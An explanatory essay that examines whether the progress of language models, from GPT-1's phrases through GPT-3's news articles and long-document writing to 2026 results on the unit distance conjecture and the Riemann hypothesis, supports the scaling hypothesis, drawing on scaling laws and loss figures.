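# Does the progress of language models from phrases to long-form writing and mathematics support the scaling hypothesis?

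## The scaling hypothesis and the argument from past improvement

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Between 2018 and 2026, these programs went from producing phrases that sounded right for a line or two, to writing essays and long documents, to proving mathematical results that had been open problems for decades. Over the same years, the companies that build them greatly increased the computing power used in training. The scaling hypothesis holds that simple neural networks become generally intelligent mainly by growing larger and learning from more data with more computing power. Many people take this history as evidence for the hypothesis, and some expect that more scaling will eventually give models the general principles of logic. Others doubt that the history can support such strong conclusions. Part of the disagreement comes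 from treating several different claims as one.

### How developers train a language model

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to bring the function's outputs closer to the desired ones. According to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, programmers specify the network's structure and the learning procedure, but not facts such as where apples grow, and they find out what the model can do after training it.

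A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The correct answers are already in the text, so developers need no human labels and can use a large part of the internet. In *Six intuitions about large language models*, Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, shows that this task involves many kinds of knowledge and skill. Completing a sentence about the capital of Denmark requires knowing a fact, choosing "zebras" over "spoon" in a list of zoo animals requires some grasp of word meanings, and filling in the answer on a first-grade arithmetic exam requires addition.

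The score for these predictions is the loss, or log-perplexity: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, leave out the opening "I" because nothing precedes it, and suppose that a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

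| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.61. Raising *e* to this power gives the perplexity, about 13.6, which means the model's uncertainty was roughly that of a choice among fourteen equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 and left the other two probabilities the same would have a loss of 2.07.

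Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's parameters. Training GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

Next-token training, or pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text and does little else on request. All later training is called post-training. Developers show the model examples of instructions and good responses, and they use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's attempts at a task and make the better ones more likely. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that post-training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it.

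A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Wei gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asks for the square of ((8−2)×3+4)³/8. To answer immediately, a model has to do the whole calculation before it writes a single letter. If it first writes 22, then 10,648, then 1,331, each number is an easy step from the text before it, and the answer, 1,771,561, follows. A chain of thought uses more computing power per answer, but it can help without any further training.

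### Versions of the hypothesis

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) described a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. According to the strong version, once researchers find a single architecture that scales and suits many kinds of task, they can simply train larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. According to the weak version, which Branwen attributed to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, general intelligence requires something like a mammalian brain, rebuilt module by module. People must first invent and tune every module, but each module improves with size. A human-level system would then be a rat-level system with more of everything. Both versions justify buying more computers, but if nobody had a new idea, progress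 would continue under the strong version and stop at the next missing module under the weak one.

The strong version contains three claims that can come apart:

- **Loss claim:** prediction error falls lawfully as models, data and training compute grow.
- **Ability claim:** falling error brings new abilities.
- **Limit claim:** continuing the process leads to general reasoning.

"Lawfully" here means according to a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or training compute, usually as a power law. For GPT-3, Branwen used loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is training compute in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 such units, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much compute gives 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces the loss by about a tenth, and halving it through compute alone would take nearly two million times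 as much. Later fits have replaced the exact trend, as CSET notes, but improvement has generally remained smooth and predictable.

Recent evidence on the loss claim comes from figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 base models, measured on one fixed sample of its own code that was held out from training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell throughout, and since early 2026 it has fallen about seven times faster than between 2022 and 2025. This is certainly evidence against the idea that pretraining has stopped producing gains, but it is a weaker test of a scaling law, because the chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the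 drop came from larger runs and how much from better methods or a higher share of code in the training data.

Wei explains the ability claim by treating overall loss as a weighted average over a vast number of small tasks. When loss falls from 4 to 3, grammar may already be as good as it can get, so the gain comes in arithmetic instead. A smooth average can therefore hide very uneven changes in individual tasks, although researchers dispute whether abilities really arrive in jumps or only seem to because of how tests are scored.

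In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) raise a more basic objection. (They also use the terms "weak" and "strong" hypothesis, but for the loss claim and the ability claim, which is a good reason to avoid those terms.) They argue that the loss claim is easy to falsify, because losses either fit a power law or don't, but uninteresting by itself, because nobody would care about loss if it had no connection to what models can do. They consider the ability claim interesting but unfalsifiable as it stands, because its proponents don't predict which abilities will appear or when. This seems right about the loose form, since a prediction that some new ability will appear can hardly fail. But the problem is how people have stated the claim, and anyone can fix it by naming a test, a score and a level of compute before the training run starts.

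The limit claim goes beyond all existing data, as Branwen admitted. He had never been convinced by the theoretical argument that perfect prediction of human text would require real understanding. Learning logic from text might take more text than exists, abstraction might need a different architecture, or networks might just keep learning facts and surface patterns forever. GPT-3 changed his mind because the benefits of scale continued past the point where many had expected them to stop. So the most prominent statement of the scaling hypothesis relied more on the record of improvement than on a proof.

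### Narrow and broad scaling

"More compute" is also ambiguous. It can mean narrow scaling, which adds compute and data only for next-token prediction, or broad scaling, which adds compute at any stage, including reinforcement learning and long chains of thought when the model is used. A few OpenAI models show why the difference matters. The figures come from Kaplan's post, as cited in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) on the Japanese news site oaoage. The capability index combines many benchmarks into one score, and OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering.

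| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell and the index rose by 10 points, as narrow scaling predicts. But the index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, although loss hardly changed. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A believer in broad scaling can count o3 as a success, at least for whatever part of the gain came from using more compute. But o3 is a problem for narrow scaling, because the larger improvement came with almost no improvement in prediction. A defender of Branwen's weak version could say that o3's gain required somebody to invent a missing module.

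The pattern also appears outside OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good base models, the capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best open models overall (52%, confidence interval 35% to 75%).

The interpretation of such results depends on what post-training does. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes most other methods as "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor. If he is right, o3 drew on intelligence that came from pretraining, and narrow scaling remains the source even where the loss did not change. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, lean toward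 the opposite view. They find it plausible that post-training on today's base models could by itself produce a superhuman AI researcher, but say it is unclear how far further progress needs better base models. Equal loss with unequal ability is consistent with both accounts. An experiment could distinguish them by applying the same reinforcement learning to base models of different quality and comparing the gains.

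In 2020 Branwen was already imagining a large predictor as the backbone of an agent that would learn by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, including coding, so the broad reading of the scaling hypothesis is fair to him. But the more training stages count as scaling, the fewer advances could count against the hypothesis.

### The argument from past improvement

With the terms in place, the popular argument looks like this:

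1. Successive language models moved from phrases to essays to mathematics.
2. Each step required the model to learn a more abstract regularity than the one before.
3. Scale caused the steps.
4. The principles of logic lie further along the same path.

Therefore, with enough scale, models will learn the principles of logic.

Dated samples and test results can settle whether premise 1 is true, if they come with a record of how many attempts the model had, whether a person picked the best one, and how much help the model got.

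Outputs alone cannot settle premise 2. In Branwen's example, a network can probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. With little data, memorising is the easier solution, and the network learns the general method only when the text contains too many sums to store. A model that has memorised a table of sums gives the same answers on those sums as a model that has learned the method. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the problems, watch the ability form during training, or look inside the network. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a case in which researchers looked inside a language model that played the board game Othello and found that it had built an internal representation of the board, which affected its moves.

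Premise 3 is a causal claim, and a timeline is poor evidence for it because too much changed at once. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, longer reasoning at the time of use, heavier reinforcement learning and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Better evidence comes from comparing models that differ only in size, or from statistical studies that separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 statistical study, finds that compute contributed more than better algorithms to the gains in the period it covers, though the algorithms' contribution was also substantial.

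No past model can directly confirm the remaining premise, premise 4. Theory can help assess it by showing whether good prediction ever requires logic, and so can the track record of people who extended earlier trends. The premise also doesn't specify how much more scaling is needed. Even if models would learn logic at some lower loss, reaching that loss could take a million times more compute, or more text than people have written.

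### What learning logic could mean

How plausible premise 4 is depends on what "learning the principles of logic" means. In the most modest sense, a model has learned logic if it usually produces valid inferences. For example, it concludes that all whales breathe air when told that all whales are mammals and that all mammals breathe air. It may reach this conclusion through logic, or because many texts on the internet say that whales breathe air.

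A more demanding sense requires a procedure that works for any content and any length. The model should still reach the right conclusion when the whales are replaced with invented words, or when the chain has a hundred links instead of two. A model that is only usually right will struggle with long chains. If it is 99% reliable at each step and can't catch its own mistakes, it will complete a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time. Branwen's contrast between stored sums and true addition fits this sense, which is also the most natural reading of "principles".

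A model might also be able to state the rules and check whether an argument obeys them. Either this ability or the general procedure can exist without the other. A pocket calculator follows the rules of addition for any numbers that fit on its display but cannot state them. A student can recite the definition of a valid argument and then accept a bad one because its conclusion sounds true. Since logic textbooks are part of the training text, a language model could well resemble the student, able to recite the rules long before it applies them dependably.

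## What successive models could write and solve, 2018 to 2026

People could generate convincing phrases long before modern language models. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon composed imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous word in real text. One sample begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the sentence as a whole is incoherent.

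Shannon's method is a simple n-gram model, which counts how often each run of n words occurs in a collection of text and predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it. Raising n soon stops helping because the number of possible runs grows exponentially. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, so the model has never counted most of the longer runs in a new text. Because n has to stay small, the model can't use the start of a paragraph to predict the end.

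Character-level neural networks don't need such counts. They predict one character at a time, using a compressed summary of the earlier text. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, trained one on the source files of an algebraic geometry textbook. It produced lemmas in convincing notation and marked one proof as omitted, but the mathematics was meaningless. It also opened one passage as a proof and closed it as a lemma, probably because the opening was too far back in the text for the network to keep track of.

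### GPT-1 and GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) was a transformer, a network in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier tokens in a fixed window. It had a little over 100 million parameters and took a month to train on eight graphics processors. Its developers mainly used it as a starting point and trained it further for each task. But according to the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, they also found that the base model could classify the sentiment of a sentence. They only had to check whether it assigned a higher probability to "very positive" or "very negative" as the continuation.

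GPT-2 followed in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters and training text from 8 million web pages. That was more than ten times GPT-1's size and data, according to *Exploring Transformers in Natural Language Generation* (2021). GPT-2 could stay on one subject for several paragraphs. In OpenAI's best-known sample, it continued two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes with a news story that included a named scientist and invented quotations, but it gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI disclosed that this sample took ten tries, and that even on familiar subjects only about half the attempts were reasonable. Typical failures were repetition, abrupt changes of subject and errors of common sense, such as fires burning under water.

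According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report on GPT-2's release, Kreps and McCain of Cornell University found that readers considered hand-picked news samples from a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time. Follow-up work replaced the hand-picking with an automatic procedure and tested more outputs. Quality rose with size at least up to 774 million parameters, but the differences were small. One article from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the real article and the outputs of the largest model.

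### GPT-3's news articles

GPT-3 allowed a cleaner test. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of nearly identical design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They gave the models the titles and subtitles of real news stories and had them write articles of about 200 words. Software selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, around 80 people in the United States judged which articles in a mixture were real and which were generated. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The control was a small model that wrote without seeing the title and with extra randomness.

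| Parameters | Readers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control (deliberately bad) | 86% | 83–90% |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

Readers found the larger models harder to detect, but the trend was uneven. Their accuracy hardly changed between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a nineteenfold increase, and fell again only with the two largest models. In a second experiment, with articles of about 500 words, readers' accuracy was 88% for the control and again 52% for GPT-3.

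The models in this comparison differ in little besides scale. They share a design, a mixture of training text and a number of tokens, so a better dataset or a new training method cannot explain why readers detected the smallest model's text 76% of the time and the largest model's 52%. The researchers did adjust some settings to each model's size, such as the learning rate, which has to be lower for large networks. They increased the number of parameters but not the amount of data. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so compute rose 1,400-fold along with the number of parameters.

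The same family of models shows a more interesting difference on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage and needs the whole paragraph to do so. When Brown and colleagues put a few solved examples in front of the question, the smallest model's accuracy dropped by almost 20%, while the largest model's rose by 10%, to 86.4%. The examples showed that the answer had to be exactly one word. The large model could use this information, and the small one only got worse. (A significant minority of LAMBADA's passages seem to have been in the training data, though the researchers' analysis suggests that this had a negligible effect.)

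The news experiment is weaker evidence about abstraction, because a model can pass such a test by learning how news sounds. GPT-3 had no access to the facts behind the titles, so it made them up, and readers often missed the inaccuracies, non sequiturs and odd phrasings. Readers most easily detected an article about an actor's tuxedo, which repeated the line "You can change your mind" several times, but only 61% identified it correctly. Only 12% correctly identified a generated story about a split in the United Methodist Church. The test also can't measure much later progress, since readers were already close to guessing. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that people reach only about 55% accuracy even with special instructions and examples, although they do better on longer texts.

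### Long documents

By 2024, models could read far more than they would write. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight leading models for articles of up to 30,000 words, such as one on the history of the Roman Empire. All eight stopped at around 2,000 words, although models of this kind could take in 100,000 tokens at once.

The researchers suspected that supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example responses, limited how much models wrote. To test this, they fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, a base model with 9 billion parameters, on three versions of the same 180,000 examples, which excluded responses longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words respectively. The 1,000-word limit kept 98% of the examples and the 2,000-word limit kept 99.9%, so adding back roughly 2% of the examples doubled the maximum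 length from about 900 to 1,800 words.

To get past this limit, Bai and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o plan a document paragraph by paragraph and write the paragraphs in order, giving it the text so far each time. This raised the model's maximum output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. They used the procedure to produce 6,000 long examples and added these to the fine-tuning data of smaller models, which could then write more than 10,000 words in a single response.

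The step from essays to long documents needed neither a larger model nor further pretraining. A defender of scaling can reply, in Pachocki's terms, that fine-tuning only harnessed an ability that came from pretraining on long texts. Bai and colleagues think so too, and the small number of examples makes this plausible. If so, the year in which models began to write long documents is a poor guide to when they became able to, because a timeline of outputs partly reflects when developers collected the right examples.

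Length is also easier to fix than quality. On requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, GPT-4o rated the quality of the planned documents at 87.5 out of 100 and its much shorter unplanned attempts at 85.3. GPT-4o had written both, so these scores deserve little weight. Even so, it rated the planned documents slightly lower for coherence and clarity, and the researchers noticed passages that restated earlier paragraphs or kept summarising. When the model wrote all the paragraphs at once, each without seeing the others, coherence dropped by 6%. None of this tests whether a model can sustain a plot or an argument over the length of a book.

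### From school problems to the Olympiad

Mathematics is harder to fake than news because an answer must be correct, not just fluent. In 2020, GPT-3 could do some three-digit arithmetic, but in 2021 even specially trained versions got most grade-school word problems wrong. The next landmark was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which secondary-school students attempt six problems, most of which require proofs.

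In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result the company later published in *Nature*, according to the project history of Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. The system solved four of the six problems, but people first had to translate them into formal language, and it needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and reached the gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. The score improved by one problem, but the conditions changed much more, which a chart of medals would not show.

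### The unit distance conjecture

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. In May 2026 an AI system solved a prominent open problem, one with no known solution. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 for the most pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n. Choosing a better scale for the grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n because C/log log n shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs.

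An internal OpenAI model disproved this. It showed that for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, n^0.014, grows slowly but without limit, and is about 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points. Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with whole a and b. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries and yield many more unit distances, and used deep results from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist.

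OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems, so the result is a selected success, although selection does not affect whether the proof is correct. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper. The number theorist Arul Shankar saw the result as evidence that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

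Others were more cautious about the originality. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The tools already existed, and the novelty was in applying them to this question. Several experts also thought that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that apply to other problems. Still, applying known tools in a distant field is a fairly demanding form of generalisation. It is difficult to see how a model could do it by recalling a stored answer when most experts believed the conjecture was true.

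### The Riemann hypothesis

Larger results followed quickly. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about parallel work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Both projects relied on Lean, according to the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

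Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeta function, in 1859. For large enough s, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only at points whose real part is ½. Equivalently, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard smooth estimate by at most a constant times √x · log x.

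In August, Anthropic reported that an earlier attempt by its AI model, Claude, had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. During that attempt, Claude raised a lower bound in a related question about the zeta function's zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. The timeline that Alpöge published with the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

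Alpöge and the model seem to have contributed different things, based on the account that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof builds on an argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a function of limited degree that vanishes many times over at each of the points to be counted. The degree limits how many times the function can vanish in total, which limits the number of points. This repeated vanishing is hard to imitate with whole numbers because it would require something like differentiating a whole number.

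Alpöge proposed combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and guided the work to an analogous situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The model suggested a long chain of theta lifts, a construction from advanced number theory, with each link imitating one further order of vanishing. For a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to X, it proposed a chain of √X links. Some of the mathematics in these later steps was outside Alpöge's expertise. Alpöge, a specialist who had prepared for this problem since his student days, chose the direction. Forshaw (2026) notes in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that an unreleased version of Claude did much of the technical work and had at least one of the central ideas. Nobody knows whether the model would have found the proof without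 him, and future models may well train on the proof now that it is public.

There is much less doubt about whether the proof is correct. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean code than people had ever written. A Lean proof could still prove a subtly different statement, rely on an unproved assumption or exploit a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled these out within a day. The statement came from Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, when there was no proof it could have been tailored to. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement exactly. Several checkers written in different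 programming languages then accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs of their own reliability.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo found the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results they depend on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

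Even an author who got 99.99% of those 1,484,729 items right would have left about 148 errors. But Lean rejects an invalid step, and the author can then try again until the step is valid. A flawless proof therefore does not require a flawless reasoner, and this one is evidence about a model working with a checker and a mathematician. It says less about how dependably the model reasons alone. Finding the right chain of ideas is a different matter, since Lean can reject a bad idea but cannot supply a good one. (Anthropic has also used AI to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, but there, as Anthropic itself points out, the novelty was in the checking.)

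People can verify the new proof much better than they can understand it. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft from 22 November, reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language and proves none of them outright.

### Comparing one generation with the next

Anyone who credits scale with this whole history has to compare systems that differ in many other ways.

| Date | System | Size or training compute | What it newly did | What changed besides scale |
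|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | Over 100 million parameters | Handled many language tasks after further training | Transformer pretrained on books, then trained for each task |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion parameters | Wrote several paragraphs on one subject | Web pages instead of books; longer window |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters; 3 × 10²³ operations | Wrote news articles that readers could hardly detect | New data mixture; longer window |
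| 2024 | GLM-4-9B with LongWriter data | 9 billion parameters | Wrote over 10,000 words in one go | 6,000 long examples in post-training |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's Olympiad system | Not published | Silver-medal standard | Reinforcement learning on proofs in Lean |
| 2025 | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Not published | Gold-medal standard | Long reasoning in ordinary language |
| May 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | Not published | Disproved the unit distance conjecture | Training as a general-purpose reasoner |
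| Nov 2026 | Unreleased Claude with Alpöge | Not published | Proved the Riemann hypothesis | Expert guidance; Lean; a recent OpenAI result |

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the most favourable case for scale. Branwen stressed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 was 117 times larger but kept an already outdated 2018 architecture. However, Brown and colleagues also changed the data, filtering a huge web crawl for quality and adding books, Wikipedia and an expanded version of GPT-2's web pages. Their smaller models offer a way to separate the effect of size from that of data and training. The GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters is slightly smaller than GPT-2, so if it writes better, the improvement must come from the data and training, and only the further gain up to 175 billion parameters can be attributed to size.

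Later generations cannot be compared this way. *Emergent abilities and grokking* illustrates progress by having successive models write the same speech, but GPT-2 and a version of GPT-3.5 continue a given text while GPT-4 is asked to write the speech, so the task changed along with the model. By 2026 the systems also differ in post-training, reasoning time, tools and human help. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power at the time of use. This isolates one part of broad scaling, though OpenAI chose the problem after it knew that its models could solve it. No family of models trained alike at different sizes is publicly available for the proofs of 2026, so outsiders are least able to connect the most impressive results to a particular amount of scale.

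## Why better prediction might require logic

The usual explanation for why predicting text should teach a model logic is that the people who wrote the text were reasoning, at least some of the time. Their reasoning partly determines which word comes next, so a model that can't follow it will predict some words badly.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), which introduced GPT-2, made the argument more precise. The web contains translations and answered questions. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would also predict these passages as well as possible, so it could translate and answer questions. Whether training can produce such a model in practice is a separate question. In the researchers' preliminary experiments with toy tasks, large models did learn the tasks by predicting text, but much more slowly than with explicit teaching.

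### Branwen's levels of loss

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen describes the stages in which a predictor would learn and gives a rough loss for each, in bits per character. One bit is the loss on a guess between two equally likely options, so a model that assigns equal probability to all 256 possible bytes has a loss of 8 bits per byte. His figures are illustrative and based on his experience with character-level networks.

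| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Spelling, punctuation, plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough grammar and word order for sentences to make sense |
| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns, genres, a few human-sounding sentences |
| About 0.7 | Whatever people use to predict text, including common sense and logic |

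A language model learns letter frequencies first because every character is evidence about them. Words take longer because each one is fairly rare. The model then learns associations, so after "Jefferson" it gives some probability to a W, and once the W appears, it gives almost all the probability to "ashington". Eventually it also learns that a word like "after" affects which president should come second. Simple n-gram models start to predict less well than the language model around this point.

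The later stages need information from further back, and they hardly change the average. Branwen's example is a sentence in which Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. If one model picks the pronoun at random and another always gets it right, the first has a loss of 1 bit at that point and the second has none. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character. Most sentences contain no such choice. If one comes up every 5,000 characters, the second model's advantage is only 0.0002 bits per character, although any reader would notice the first model's mistakes.

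Reasoning errors are rarer still. For example, a character dies and is alive again ten sentences later, or ice cream melts in the freezer. Branwen concludes that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable and that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

The Janelle example is weaker than it looks, because a model only has to associate a name with a pronoun to get it right. A model could get far down the table with associations like this. The human level of 0.7 at the bottom is also doubtful. Shannon's 1951 estimates, which Branwen quotes, range from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) lists GPT-3's loss as 0.624 bits per byte on one collection of web pages and 1.37 on a set of mathematics problems (a byte is one character in plain English text). The first figure is already below 0.7, yet GPT-3 made up facts and failed at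 school arithmetic. It probably scored better on the web pages because it had trained on a very similar collection. Still, a loss of 0.7 means little unless people and models predict the same text, and Branwen could find no human scores for the web text that OpenAI used.

Branwen doubted this argument partly because text might run short, and partly because it reminded him of algorithms that solve every problem in theory but need a computer bigger than the universe. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but nothing guaranteed that training would reach that loss. Even with enough text, the models might have to be 100 orders of magnitude larger. The blogger nostalgebraist has raised a related objection, that loss can keep falling without reasoning getting any better.

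### The scaling laws

How low the loss will go is an empirical question. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fits three power laws to the loss of transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. Each law applies when only the quantity in its row limits the model's performance.

| Limiting quantity | Loss |
|---|---|
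| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 |
| Training compute, C | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 |

L is the loss per token in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. C is the compute, in the same units as in Branwen's formula for GPT-3, assuming developers use it as efficiently as possible. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95.

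All three formulas approach zero, which real losses can't do because nobody's writing is completely predictable. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) therefore added a constant for most other kinds of data: L = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α. Here x is model size or compute, x₀ and α are fitted numbers, and L∞ is the irreducible loss, an estimate of how unpredictable the data are in themselves. For language, even GPT-3's losses were too far above L∞ to estimate it.

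The same experiments give some support to Branwen's claim about the last bits. When the researchers trained their image models further to classify pictures, the larger ones kept doing better, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling. The results on computer-generated mathematics problems give his claim less support. Larger models did better on problems harder than those in training, but only as much as their better performance on problems like those in training would predict, so size brought no additional ability to extrapolate.

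Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined model size and data in one formula, which they fitted to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The formula explains the result of a comparison between two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which took about the same compute to train.

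| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

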